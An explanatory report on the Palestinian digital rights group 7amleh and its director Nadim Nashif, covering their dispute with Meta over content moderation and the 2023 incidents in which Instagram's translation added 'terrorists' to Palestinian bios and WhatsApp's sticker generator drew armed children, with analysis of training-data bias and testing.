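# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh on bias against Palestinians in Meta's machine translation and AI-generated images

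## 7amleh and its dispute with Meta before October 2023

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian digital rights organisation based in Haifa, Israel, and directed by Nadim Nashif. It has argued for years that social media companies unfairly restrict Palestinian users, and most of its complaints concern Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In autumn 2023, two of Meta's AI features tied Palestinians to violence. Instagram's automatic translation put the word "terrorists" into users' profile text, and WhatsApp's sticker generator drew armed children for prompts about Palestinians. Nashif and 7amleh saw these as signs of biased training data and weak checking at Meta. Their criticism grew out of an older dispute over different software, which helps Meta decide which posts to take down.

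### Nashif and 7amleh

Nashif, Laura Samara and Manar Ya'aqub founded 7amleh in 2013, according to a profile by the European Endowment for Democracy, one of its funders. The name is Arabic for "campaign". The 7 stands for an Arabic letter, and English speakers can say "hamleh". Nashif came to digital rights from community organising. His biography on the site of Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, lists more than 20 years of youth and community work, including founding Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and the youth wing of the Balad political party.

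In an early interview with APC, an international network of digital rights groups, Nashif described 7amleh's work mainly as training. It taught people in places such as Al Zarnouq, an unrecognised village in the Naqab desert, to document abuses and make their own case online. Nashif also said both Israel and the Palestinian Authority restricted its work and that funders were hard to find. Today most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities", which 7amleh states on its *About Us* page because Israeli law requires disclosure.

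7amleh bases its dispute with Meta mostly on documentation. In 2021, with a grant from the Endowment, it built an online database called 7or, where any Palestinian can report a removed post, a restricted account or a threat. Staff then take the cases to Meta, TikTok or YouTube and ask for a remedy. They also use the material in public campaigns and annual reports. 7amleh's *Hashtag Palestine 2022* counted 1,119 violations that year, including acts by Israeli and Palestinian authorities as well as by companies.

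The busiest period before 2023 was May 2021. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and users complained that their posts about it were disappearing. CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023) recounts that 7amleh put up a form for such complaints and received five hundred in about two weeks. Mona Shtaya, then 7amleh's advocacy manager, wrote in CJR's *When content moderation is selective* (2023) that 85 percent of the complaints concerned Meta's platforms and that 7amleh got many of the posts restored because they had not broken any rules.

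These counts come from people who knew of 7amleh and chose to write to it, so they cannot show how often Meta wrongly removed Palestinian posts, or whether it did so more often than for other users. The restored posts are better evidence, because the platforms reversed their own decisions.

### Three kinds of automated system

The quarrel has come to involve three kinds of software, which public argument often lumps together as "the algorithm".

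Machine translation models are trained on large collections of text, mainly sentences paired with their translations. They use these examples to predict which words are likely in the other language, rather than looking words up in a dictionary. A translation can therefore read fluently but contain something that isn't in the original. The risk is greater for slang and dialect, where there are fewer examples.

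An image generator, such as the one behind WhatsApp's stickers, learns from captioned pictures which shapes, objects and settings tend to go with which words. A short prompt, such as a request for a boy, leaves nearly everything unspecified, including what he wears, where he stands and what he holds. The model fills in these details from the associations it learned.

A moderation classifier sorts posts into categories, such as hostile or not hostile, and attaches a degree of confidence, but it doesn't generate text or images. It is trained on posts that human reviewers have already judged. The company decides how confident the classifier must be before anything happens to a post. According to Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, Meta's standard threshold for Instagram comments was 80 percent. Meta sets this threshold as a matter of policy and can change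 it without retraining the classifier.

The systems are trained on different data, so they fail in different ways. Reviewers who misjudge Arabic posts will spoil a classifier trained on their decisions, but those decisions need not affect a translation model or a collection of captioned pictures. Proof of bias in Meta's moderation therefore does not prove bias in its translations or stickers. All three could still share a cause, such as Meta failing to test any of them properly on content about Palestinians, but that would need separate evidence.

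### The "good morning" arrest of 2017

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because Facebook had mistranslated his post, Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. On 15 October 2017 the man had posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank where he worked. Facebook translated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police relied on the translation and concluded that he was planning an attack. They later released him.

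The Israeli newspaper Haaretz is the source for most of the details, including that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and released him, according to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Why the software erred is unclear. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's rendering of the phrase in Latin letters was not a real word but resembled the verb "to hurt", an account repeated in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. This explanation is puzzling, as a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, noted, because a program that translates Arabic script has no evident need for a Latin spelling. Facebook had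 announced only that August that it was moving to neural machine translation, according to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*, but the timing alone does not show that the new system caused the error.

The case is a stock example in the literature on Palestinians and social media. Alhamdan and Aspen (2021), in *How social media is failing Palestinians*, cite it to show how poorly platforms handle Arabic. It shows that a harmless Arabic phrase could be translated as a threat, and that officials might act on the translation without asking anyone who knew the language. But a single error is weak evidence about whether Facebook's mistakes in Arabic leaned towards violent meanings more than its mistakes in other languages did.

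### The BSR report on May 2021

7amleh had long asked Meta for an independent review of its moderation, and the removal of one post led to such a review. In May 2021, Facebook took down an Al Jazeera post that an Egyptian user had shared, citing its policy on "dangerous individuals and organizations", which restricted praise and support of listed groups. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review such decisions, found no violation. In September 2021 it recommended an outside study of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta gave the work to the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, studied internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022. 7amleh worked with BSR throughout.

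BSR concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' rights to freedom of expression, assembly, political participation and non-discrimination, and so their ability to tell others what was happening to them. Meta had wrongly removed Arabic content at a higher rate per user than Hebrew content. Its systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts far more often than Hebrew ones before anyone had reported them. One reason was that Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up, and Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also found incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas that Meta had missed, and Israeli accounts that it had penalised in error.

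In its report, BSR attributed the imbalance to several causes, only some of which involve machine learning. Reviewers did not always know the dialect of the posts they reviewed. If such a reviewer marks a harmless Palestinian phrase as a violation, that decision enters the training data and the classifier learns to flag similar phrases, repeating the mistake on a much larger scale. BSR thought this likely for Palestinian Arabic, which is also less common than other dialects. It asked Meta to investigate further and did not publish error rates.

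Other causes lay in law and policy. Meta's list of dangerous organisations draws on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups and individuals. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising a listed group in its role as a government, so Meta could severely penalise Palestinians for ordinary political talk. Another error came from human carelessness rather than from anything a model had learned. A worker at an outsourcing firm, copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a block list. Searches for the hashtag stopped working, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

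BSR "did not identify" intentional bias, meaning treating people differently on purpose, at Meta as a whole or among individual employees. It did find various instances of unintentional bias, where rules that look neutral, or that exist for legal reasons, affect some people differently. Limits in its evidence could have made bias look smaller or larger than it was. Meta supplied the internal data. Nobody had figures on how many Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules, so BSR could not say how much of the difference in enforcement reflected a difference in content.

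The report satisfied neither side's advocates. A joint statement by rights groups, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), welcomed it but referred to Meta's "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians, which goes beyond what BSR found. NGO Monitor's *The Influence of Political Advocacy NGOs on Meta’s Human Rights Content Moderation* argued that political campaign groups had too much influence on the review. That objection applies more to the interviews than to the lack of a Hebrew classifier, which Meta did not dispute.

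### What Meta promised

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it would study the feasibility of six, and refused one, a request to fund research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added in a footnote that publishing the reply did not mean accepting any of BSR's findings. In later updates, Meta (2023) and Meta (2025) reported the following on the promises most relevant to automated systems and to 7amleh's later demands.

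| BSR's recommendation | Meta's reply in September 2022 | What Meta reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Assessing feasibility | In progress in 2023; launched in November 2024 |
| Assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Implementing | Complete in 2023 |
| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Implementing; one already launched | Complete in 2023 |
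| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Assessing feasibility | In progress in 2023; no further action in 2025 |
| Disclose government reports of content that is legal but may break Meta's rules | Implementing | Still in progress in 2025 |

Meta counted a recommendation as "complete" when it had fully or partly delivered what it had committed to, which could be less than BSR had asked for. For the Arabic classifier, Meta had finished an analysis and planned to add software that recognises a post's dialect. This helps route the post to a suitable reviewer but does not by itself improve the judgment of hostile speech in Palestinian Arabic. By its final count, in 2025, Meta had fully implemented 16 recommendations, including four that it regarded as already done in September 2022. One other was in progress, and Meta had closed four others without further action.

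The Hebrew classifier is the clearest example of the gap. Meta reported in September 2023 that it was complete. Shtaya wrote that soon after 7 October, Meta admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, for lack of data. In its 2022 reply, Meta had mentioned the general problem that classifiers need large amounts of text, which is scarcer in less widely spoken languages. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch judged in *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) that Meta's conduct during the new war showed it had not delivered on its commitments.

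### The positions on the eve of the war

In *Meta and human rights in Palestine*, an opinion piece published the same month, Nashif (2022) presented the BSR report, which Meta had commissioned, as recognition of bias against Palestinians and their supporters. Shtaya went further in February 2023, writing that the report "proved" Meta's policies biased and leaving out BSR's word "unintentional". 7amleh also pointed beyond software to the Israeli government's cyber unit, which asks platforms to remove posts. According to Israeli figures cited by CJR, the unit sent Google and Facebook more than fourteen thousand such requests in 2018, and the companies granted about 90 percent. In the same CJR article, from November 2023, Nashif disputed Meta's assurance that its rules apply equally to everyone: "you check that claim and you find that it's not real."

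Meta had conceded much less. Its 2023 update repeated the footnote declining to accept BSR's findings, and in its own summary, Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, it emphasized the "good practice" that BSR had seen in its crisis response. Meta could also answer the charge of deliberate bias by citing BSR, which had found none.

On 27 September 2023, ten days before the Hamas attack, 7amleh (2023) responded to Meta's update. It welcomed the Hebrew classifier, the work on Arabic dialects and the planned overhaul of the dangerous organisations policy, but complained that Meta had closed several recommendations too early. It also asked for data on how accurately the Hebrew classifier detected hate speech and for figures on government takedown requests. More than 75 percent of the cases users sent to 7or in 2022 and 2023 concerned Meta's platforms. All the demands were about moderation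 and Meta's accountability for it, and the statement did not mention translation or generated images.

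## The two failures of autumn 2023 and the responses to them

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's war in Gaza, many users complained that Instagram was hiding their posts about Palestinians. On 15 October, as these complaints continued, one user showed that Instagram's automatic translation could turn a Palestinian profile into a sentence about terrorists. On 2 November, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's sticker generator produced images of guns for prompts about Palestinians. Meta apologised for the translation. When asked about the stickers, it said that generative AI, which produces new text or images from a prompt, makes mistakes. 7amleh and its allies soon attributed both failures to biased training data.

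### The translation on Instagram

An Instagram profile includes a short text, the bio, with a "See translation" button. A user who went by khanman1996 on Instagram and ytkingkhan on TikTok had three things in his bio: the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji, and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah* ("praise be to God"), an everyday expression of thanks. The technology news site 404 Media reported that when he pressed the button, Instagram returned "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

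The user was not Palestinian, but wanted to check a problem that a Palestinian friend, who wished to stay anonymous, had told him about. According to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*, he posted a screen recording of the result on Sunday, 15 October. The best-documented example is therefore a test rather than a Palestinian user's own profile. Meta acknowledged the fault but did not say how many profiles it had affected.

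He also tried the bio with only the Arabic phrase left in, and Instagram correctly translated it as "Thank God". The error therefore also required the word "Palestinian", the flag, or both, but he had removed those two together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The BBC described no trial with another nationality, such as "Egyptian", in the same place, which would have shown whether the error was particular to Palestinians. Some later accounts did not mention that the error required a combination. Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war* reported that it affected people who had the word, the flag or the Arabic phrase in their profiles. That would have made the error far more common than the trials suggest, since a great many Arabic speakers use the phrase.

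After the user posted about the problem, the translation of the same bio changed to "Palestinian terrorists", followed by the flag and "Praise be to Allah". This was at least the second wrong translation. It kept the order of the original and inserted one word, whereas the first, which made the news, had added a whole claim about what Palestinians were doing. 404 Media gave no reason for the change.

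Meta said "briefly" and gave no times, so the error may have lasted a few hours or a few days. In a video posted after the fix, the user said that the error had been up for at least three hours. 404 Media published its first report on Thursday 19 October, and Meta told the site that it had already fixed the problem. After the fix, Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani site, found that Instagram translated the whole combination as "Thank God". If that is exact, Instagram was leaving out the word "Palestinian", but Meta did not say what it had changed.

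### The stickers on WhatsApp

WhatsApp's sticker generator draws small cartoon images from a user's typed prompt. The Guardian tried it with several prompts and collected screenshots from users. Other outlets then summarised the results, including Arab News (*WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'*, 2023), Digital Watch (*Whatsapp's AI image generator shows boy holding a gun-like firearm*) and the newspaper Metro, whose article the British site SACPA reposted.

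| Prompt | What the generator drew | Account |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim boy Palestinian" | Four images of children, one of them a boy with an AK-47-style rifle | SACPA, which gives the prompt as "Muslim boy Palestine" |
| "Palestine" | A hand holding a gun; in another trial, a man with what looked like an AK-47 | SACPA; Arab News |
| "Palestinian" | A man with a gun, in a user's screenshots | SACPA |
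| "Israeli boy" | Children playing football and reading | Arab News |
| "Israel army" | Soldiers smiling and praying, with no guns | Digital Watch |

The two men with guns may be the same picture, which the outlets have matched to different prompts.

Three of the four children in the best-known result were unarmed, which coverage such as Arab News's reference to "boys bearing arms" can obscure. The result also doesn't show that the generator armed a quarter of the Palestinian boys it drew, because it is a single set of images and the summaries don't include how many times the Guardian ran each prompt.

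The accounts disagree about whether other users got the same results. Metro reported that they did, while Digital Watch and Mezha.Media's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) reported that results varied. Mezha.Media added that all three Palestinian prompts still produced weapons in some form. The images probably differed from user to user but repeatedly included weapons, which would reconcile the accounts and mean that the armed boy was not an isolated result.

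The Israeli prompts were not exact counterparts. "Muslim boy Palestinian" names a religion as well as a nationality, while "Israeli boy" names only a nationality, so the word "Muslim" could account for some of the difference between the results. The comparison with "Israel army" is harder to explain this way. The generator drew no weapons for that prompt, although a user might well expect them in a picture of an army. It drew a gun for the prompt "Palestine", which mentions neither a person nor a weapon.

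Meta had already had a public warning about the tool. In early October, users were sharing violent and offensive stickers they had made with it, including one of Mickey Mouse holding a machine gun, according to *Meta's AI Sticker Tool Generates Offensive and Inappropriate Content Across Platforms* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database. Those reports showed that the tool's safeguards did not block images of weapons. But many of the people who made those stickers were trying to get inappropriate images from it, while the prompts about Palestinians contained nothing violent.

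Metro cited a source who said that Meta employees had also noticed the problem with the Palestinian stickers and escalated it internally. Metro gave no date, so it is unclear whether managers knew before the Guardian published its story. It is also unclear what they did with the employees' reports.

Politicians took up both cases. An Australian senator called for an inquiry into the stickers. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote to Meta about news reports of Instagram "censoring or mistranslating" Palestinian content. The letter also cited a report that Instagram had labelled the Palestinian flag emoji "potentially offensive", which is a moderation issue. Warren's office treated translation and moderation as parts of one problem, much as 7amleh did.

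### Meta's two statements

Meta gave the same reply about the translation to several outlets, including the BBC, 404 Media and Gizmodo (*Instagram Apologizes for Putting 'Terrorist' In Palestinian Users' Bios*). It said it had fixed "a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products" and added, "We sincerely apologise that this happened."

Meta said of the stickers that, as it had stated when it launched the feature, the models could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs, according to Mezha.Media. OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023) lists a headline quoting Meta's promise to "continue to improve these features". Arab News reported that a spokesperson also said the company was aware of the issue and addressing it.

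Meta described the translation error as a fault that it had found and fixed. It attributed the images to a general weakness of the technology that it had warned users about, and announced no fix. The warning is a fair point about generative models, but it does not explain why guns appeared for Palestinian prompts and not for "Israel army". Meta's apology for the translation error did not mention the word "terrorists" or the people Instagram had applied it to. The phrase "some of our products" implies that the error went beyond Instagram bios, though Meta named no other product.

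Meta was more forthcoming about a separate bug that had cut the reach of some Instagram Stories, which are posts that vanish after 24 hours. On the same Sunday that the user posted the translation, Meta's communications director, Andy Stone, wrote on X that the bug had affected Stories that reshared Reels (short videos) or other users' content. He said that it "affected accounts equally around the globe" and had nothing to do with subject matter. Outsiders could not check these claims, but Meta said nothing as specific about the translation. Six days after Meta's apology, 404 Media still had no explanation, according to its follow-up article, *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. In the meantime, people had begun to blame a disgruntled employee or interference by a state, though 404 Media offered no evidence for either theory.

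There is no good evidence that Meta also apologised for the stickers, though some readers came to believe it had. *WhatsApp AI tool shows kids with guns when prompted with 'Palestine'*, in the Indian newspaper The Siasat Daily, says under its headline that the company "later apologised for that by calling it a 'glitch'". This probably confuses the stickers with the translation error. Meta's known apology concerns "inappropriate Arabic translations", and the sticker statement that other outlets quoted contains no apology. Even in the translation apology, Meta referred to "a problem", not a "glitch". The word was common in the wider argument. The user who ran the trials spoke of a glitch, and Global Voices' *Digital blackout* (2023) accused Meta of "blaming glitches" to conceal biased moderation.

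### Nashif, 7amleh and the coalition

Nashif's first published remarks that October, to the Guardian, were about the visibility of posts. Document Journal's *Amidst a global humanitarian crisis, Instagram users say they're censored* (2023) quotes him as saying that 7amleh had seen "a significant spike" in Palestinians and their allies reporting "limited reach and errors" with what they posted about the crisis. He called this "a trend of Meta in times of crisis". Meta had attributed the trouble to the volume of content and denied intending to suppress a particular community. "Errors" is a loose word, but in context it refers to trouble with posting. In these remarks, Nashif did not comment on the translation or offer a theory about training data.

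That theory appeared in a 7amleh briefing from around the end of October. The translation was one of ten complaints about Meta in the briefing, most of them about moderation, such as low views on Stories, new limits on comments and hidden flag emojis. 7amleh complained that Meta claimed to have fixed the "bug" without explaining it. It also wrote that Meta had used the word "hallucinations" in its apology but "did not address bias in underlying training data".

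That criticism was right that Meta had given no explanation, but its second half went further than the evidence. The briefing links to 404 Media's follow-up article, in which the reporter uses the word "hallucinations" when describing how researchers talk about translation errors. The word does not appear in the apology Meta gave 404 Media. In the same article, two researchers suggested biased training data as a likely source of the error but said they could not be certain. 7amleh presented this possibility as a known defect that Meta was avoiding.

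On 7 November the Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition, a group of Palestinian human rights and civil society organisations, addressed both incidents in a joint statement, which 7amleh's *Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition Calls on Meta to Stop Dehumanizing Palestinians* (2023) reproduces in full. The coalition wrote that the two cases "indicate a persistent issue" and reflect a wider dehumanisation of Palestinians by AI "due to bias in training datasets". It offered no further evidence for this cause. It also described the cases loosely, leaving out the flag and shortening the output to "Palestinian Terrorist".

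Most of the statement was about moderation. The coalition cited the BSR report's finding that Meta had harmed Palestinian users' rights in May 2021, and argued that the pattern was continuing. It complained that Meta had lowered the confidence its automated systems needed before acting on Arabic or Palestinian content from 80 percent to 25 percent. 7amleh's briefing had made the same complaint and given Meta's reason, a larger volume of violating content in Arabic. With a threshold that low, the systems will act on many posts they rate as probably harmless. This complaint has the clearest cause of any the coalition made. Meta's management chose the threshold, so an audit of training data would neither reveal nor correct it.

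The coalition asked for "an immediate and comprehensive audit" of all datasets used to train AI for content moderation. It also asked for an inquiry into "the recent events related to Meta's AI models", with full transparency about the sources and characteristics of the datasets. Read literally, the audit was limited to moderation data, so only the inquiry would have covered the two incidents. The coalition may have meant the audit more broadly, and the reference to "these datasets" in its second demand allows that reading.

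The remaining demands were closer to what 7amleh had been asking for before the war. The coalition wanted Meta to publish its thresholds and moderation criteria, stop restricting the reach of Palestinian users, and make exceptions for newsworthy posts so that journalists could keep reporting. It also called on Meta to fully activate its Hebrew classifiers, because hostile posts in Hebrew were staying up.

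7amleh adopted the coalition's explanation of the two incidents, repeating it almost word for word, including the phrase about training datasets, in *Digital Suppression During War* (2023), a report on the first month of the conflict. The rest of the report draws on press reports, figures from the Israeli government's cyber unit and 7amleh's own records. 7amleh's 7or database had recorded 879 verified violations on Meta's platforms in that month, 336 of censorship and 543 of hate speech, incitement or other harassment. These figures cover what users posted and what happened to their posts, not how often Meta's AI tools produced violent images or words about Palestinians. 7amleh did not report testing either tool itself.

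"How Meta is once again failing Palestinians", an article for Middle East Eye, was a more personal response. 7amleh (2023) printed its opening in a newsletter on 17 November. The newsletter has no byline, but the writer mentions "my seven years running" 7amleh, which suggests it was Nashif, the director. The article begins "As a Palestinian, Meta has failed me once again". Drawing on the Guardian's report, the writer called the stickers "blatantly racist portrayals of Palestinians" and presented them as the latest in a series of problems at Meta. The opening does not mention the translation or training data. Its main charge is that "relying on biased generative AI, whether for emojis or content moderation, dehumanises Palestinians".

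That sentence treats the classifiers central to 7amleh's older complaints as generative AI, which they are not. But the moral complaint does not depend on the technical one. A Palestinian who sees a child drawn with a rifle has reason to feel insulted, whether the cause was the training data, a missing filter or something else.

Moderation remained Nashif's main concern. When CJR interviewed him for its 27 November article, 7amleh had received more than 1,400 reports since 7 October, compared with about 1,100 in all of 2022. The article covers removed posts, hidden hashtags and Meta's new Hebrew classifiers, but doesn't mention the translation or the stickers. Nashif said of the classifiers, "They're doing something. But it's not very effective."

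## Do training data and poor testing explain the outputs?

The case against Meta is that Instagram's translation and WhatsApp's stickers linked Palestinians with violence even though nothing users had typed did. By this argument, the models must have learned the link from their training data, and Meta would have found the problem before users did if it had tested the two features properly.

On 7 November 2023, 7amleh published a statement in which it and its coalition allies blamed biased training data. They assumed the inputs were innocent and did not discuss testing before release. Nadah Feteih, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley, made the argument about testing the same day in *When AI Systems Fail*. Feteih (2023) wrote that Meta employees from the affected communities had noticed and reported both faults, and that such reports "should not replace sufficient testing and red teaming".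 Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

The claim about the inputs is easy to accept, but the claims about data and testing need more support.

### How a translation can gain a word

Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, gave 404 Media the fullest public account of what might have gone wrong on Instagram. They drew on a paper they had published a few months earlier about multilingual language models, which are trained on text in dozens of languages, most of it English.

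A language model learns which words tend to appear together. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) explains that a multilingual model can carry these links from one language to another, which helps when a language has little text. A model that has rarely seen the Hindi words for "cold" and "shawl" together can still connect them, because the English words often occur together. But the model can also carry over a link that doesn't belong. For example, it might link the Basque word for dove with peace, as in English, though the Basque word can be an insult. The paper is mainly about software that analyses text, such as hate speech detectors, so applying it to Instagram's translations requires a further inference.

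Older translation software worked roughly word by word. Nicholas told 404 Media that newer systems process more words at once and map them onto a larger range of possible outputs. The result has to match the source and also read like normal text in the target language. When the source offers little to go on, the output can depend mostly on what the model has learned about normal text. Nicholas and Bhatia describe an extreme case in which a Google Translate user pasted in the word "dog" about two dozen times, asked for a translation from Maori to English, and got a passage about the return of Jesus at the end of days. Religious texts make up much of the available data in many smaller languages.

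The Instagram bio was also hard to translate because it had an English word, an emoji and a short Arabic phrase, with no verb to connect them. "Palestinian" is often an adjective in English, so a model generating an ordinary sentence would tend to put a noun after it.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a learned association can outweigh the input. Suppose the model scores each candidate translation on how well it fits the input and on how common such wording is in English text, then multiplies the two scores.

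| Candidate translation | Fit with the input | How common in English | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| "Terrorists" added, input is a short, unclear bio | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| "Terrorists" added, input is a full, clear sentence | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

For the short bio, the accurate translation fits five times better but still scores lower, because the other wording is ten times as common in the training text. If the user had written a full sentence about being a teacher from Nablus, the added word would fit so badly that the accurate version would score higher. Real systems combine fit and frequency in a single calculation, but the trade-off is similar. Translation software also normally returns the candidate with the highest score, so a moderate tilt in the data can become a constant error. Here, a two-to-one advantage produces the wrong translation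 every time, rather than two times in three.

This account fits the trial in which Instagram correctly translated the Arabic phrase when it appeared alone. It also fits the longer of the two wrong translations, whose clause about fighting for freedom reads like something a language model composed. The obvious alternative is a bad entry in a list typed by a person. Meta had made that kind of mistake before, when a contractor's copying error blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, but a bad list entry would be unlikely to add a whole clause. A learned association is the best available explanation, though only Meta could confirm it.

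### Which model, and which data?

Outsiders don't know which model Instagram was using. Meta had released the translation model NLLB-200, which covers 200 languages, in 2022 and another, SeamlessM4T, in August 2023. 404 Media asked Meta whether SeamlessM4T had translated the bios and got no answer. Meta had said that SeamlessM4T learned from tens of billions of sentences from the public web, but would not name the exact sources.

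They also do not know which part of the training data caused the error. Nicholas asked whether the bias lay "in the English data, or the Arabic data, or somewhere else", and pointed out that the best remedy depends on the answer. Bhatia suspected a shortage of text in less widely spoken Arabic dialects. That shortage is a problem for Meta's moderation, but it explains this error poorly, because *alhamdulillah* is not specific to any dialect. If the word "terrorists" came from English writing about Palestinians, adding more Palestinian Arabic to the training data might not have removed it.

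Later research doesn't support the assumption that English is always the source of the problem. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested the same models in English and Arabic. The models were better in English than in Arabic at filling in blanks in a text with words suited to Arab culture. In Arabic, they recognised Western names and terms better than Arab ones, and this difference was much smaller in English.

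An audit of training datasets, the coalition's main remedy, may not catch every error. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were about 34 percent lower in the attacker's language, plus or minus 11 points. Some of this probably reflects differences in what people write in each language. But for the Israeli strikes, the model's death tolls in both languages were higher than those in Arabic news reports from the days after each attack. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model had attached numbers from deadlier or more famous attacks to the wrong events. Checking those news reports for accuracy would not have revealed this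 error, which arose in how the model combined them and appeared only when the researchers tested its outputs.

More is known about the models behind the stickers, but not about what caused the outputs. According to Feteih, the feature used two Meta models, the language model Llama 2 and the image generator Emu. Either model could have introduced the gun. If Llama 2 expanded a one-word prompt into a longer description before Emu drew it, the association may have come from written text rather than captioned pictures.

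Safeguards could also explain part of the contrast with "Israel army", which produced soldiers without guns. A filter that removed weapons whenever a prompt contained the word "army" would not have affected the prompt "Palestine". There is no direct evidence of such a filter in WhatsApp, but safeguards in other products react to particular words. Attia (2026), in *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, gave Google's Gemini pairs of prompts with and without terms such as "Israel" and "Palestine", and it refused more often when the terms were present. Attia ran each prompt only once, so the size of that effect is uncertain. If a filter explained the missing guns, Meta would still have protected one group and not the other from being shown with weapons, but the fault would lie in the filter's design.

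### Would testing have found the faults?

Training data and poor testing probably explain the stickers. In the best-known result, one image in four showed a gun. If that was the true rate and each image was an independent draw, a tester who generated 11 images would have had about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one gun (1 − 0.75¹¹). Three requests, at four images each, would have produced enough images.

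The true rate may have been lower. Bhuiyan (2023) noted in the Guardian article *Meta faces allegations of racism against Palestinians over WhatsApp's AI sticker generator* that results varied between users. If only one image in 20 had a gun, a test of 11 images would include one just 43 percent of the time, and a tester would need 59 images for a 95 percent chance. That is still little work, since 59 images for each of 200 nationalities would make 11,800, which one person could check in about two working days at five seconds each.

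A gun in a picture of a Palestinian boy doesn't show bias by itself, because the generator might put guns in pictures of everyone. A substitution test would check this by changing only the group in the prompt: "Palestinian boy", "Israeli boy", "Egyptian boy", "Ukrainian boy". A second series would vary religion and leave out nationality, to isolate the effect of the word "Muslim". People who couldn't see the prompts would then count the images that contain weapons. About 50 images per group would usually be enough to tell a rate of 25 percent from one of 5 percent.

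The translation error was harder to find, because a tester who entered ordinary Arabic sentences would have missed it. A substitution test would try every combination of the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase, then swap in other nationalities and their flags. If "Egyptian" also produced "terrorists", the association would apply to Arabs or Muslims more generally.

Software could do most of this work. Combining 200 nationalities, with and without a flag, with 50 common Arabic phrases gives 20,000 short bios. A program could translate them all and report any result with a violent word that had no counterpart in the source. Meta had good reason to run such a check after the 2017 "good morning" arrest. But someone would still have had to think of mixing languages and emoji in one input, as real users do. Nicholas suggested bringing in Arabic-language researchers, who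 might spot such problems sooner, but said he did not know how much of this "could have been prevented beforehand".

Meta could have foreseen the general problem with both features. Nicholas and Bhatia recount that in 2021 researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to continue a sentence beginning "Two Muslims walked into a". The completions were violent 66 percent of the time, three times the rate for other religious groups. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) documented stereotypes in publicly available image generators about a year before the sticker controversy. Meta may have run tests for stereotypes that it never described, but any such tests either missed the images of armed children or did not lead Meta to stop the release.

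### What other tests have found

The sticker generator produced a stereotype again in August 2024. Jewish Insider's *WhatsApp’s AI-powered sticker generator advances antisemitic stereotypes* reported that the prompt "Jew" produced a man holding a dollar sign. His skin colour and clothes varied between attempts, but the dollar sign was always there. "Christian" and "Muslim" produced no negative stereotypes. Jewish Insider did not report how many attempts it made, but if the image appeared every time, testing the prompt once would have revealed it. By then the feature used a newer language model, Llama 3, and nine months had passed since the Guardian's story.

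This is the best evidence that Meta's checks were weak, because the prompt was a single word for a group that is an obvious target of stereotypes. It also suggests that the tool's faults were not limited to Palestinians. The harmless result for "Muslim" may be due to specific fixes Meta made after 2023, although the earlier complaints were about prompts that named Palestine or Palestinians.

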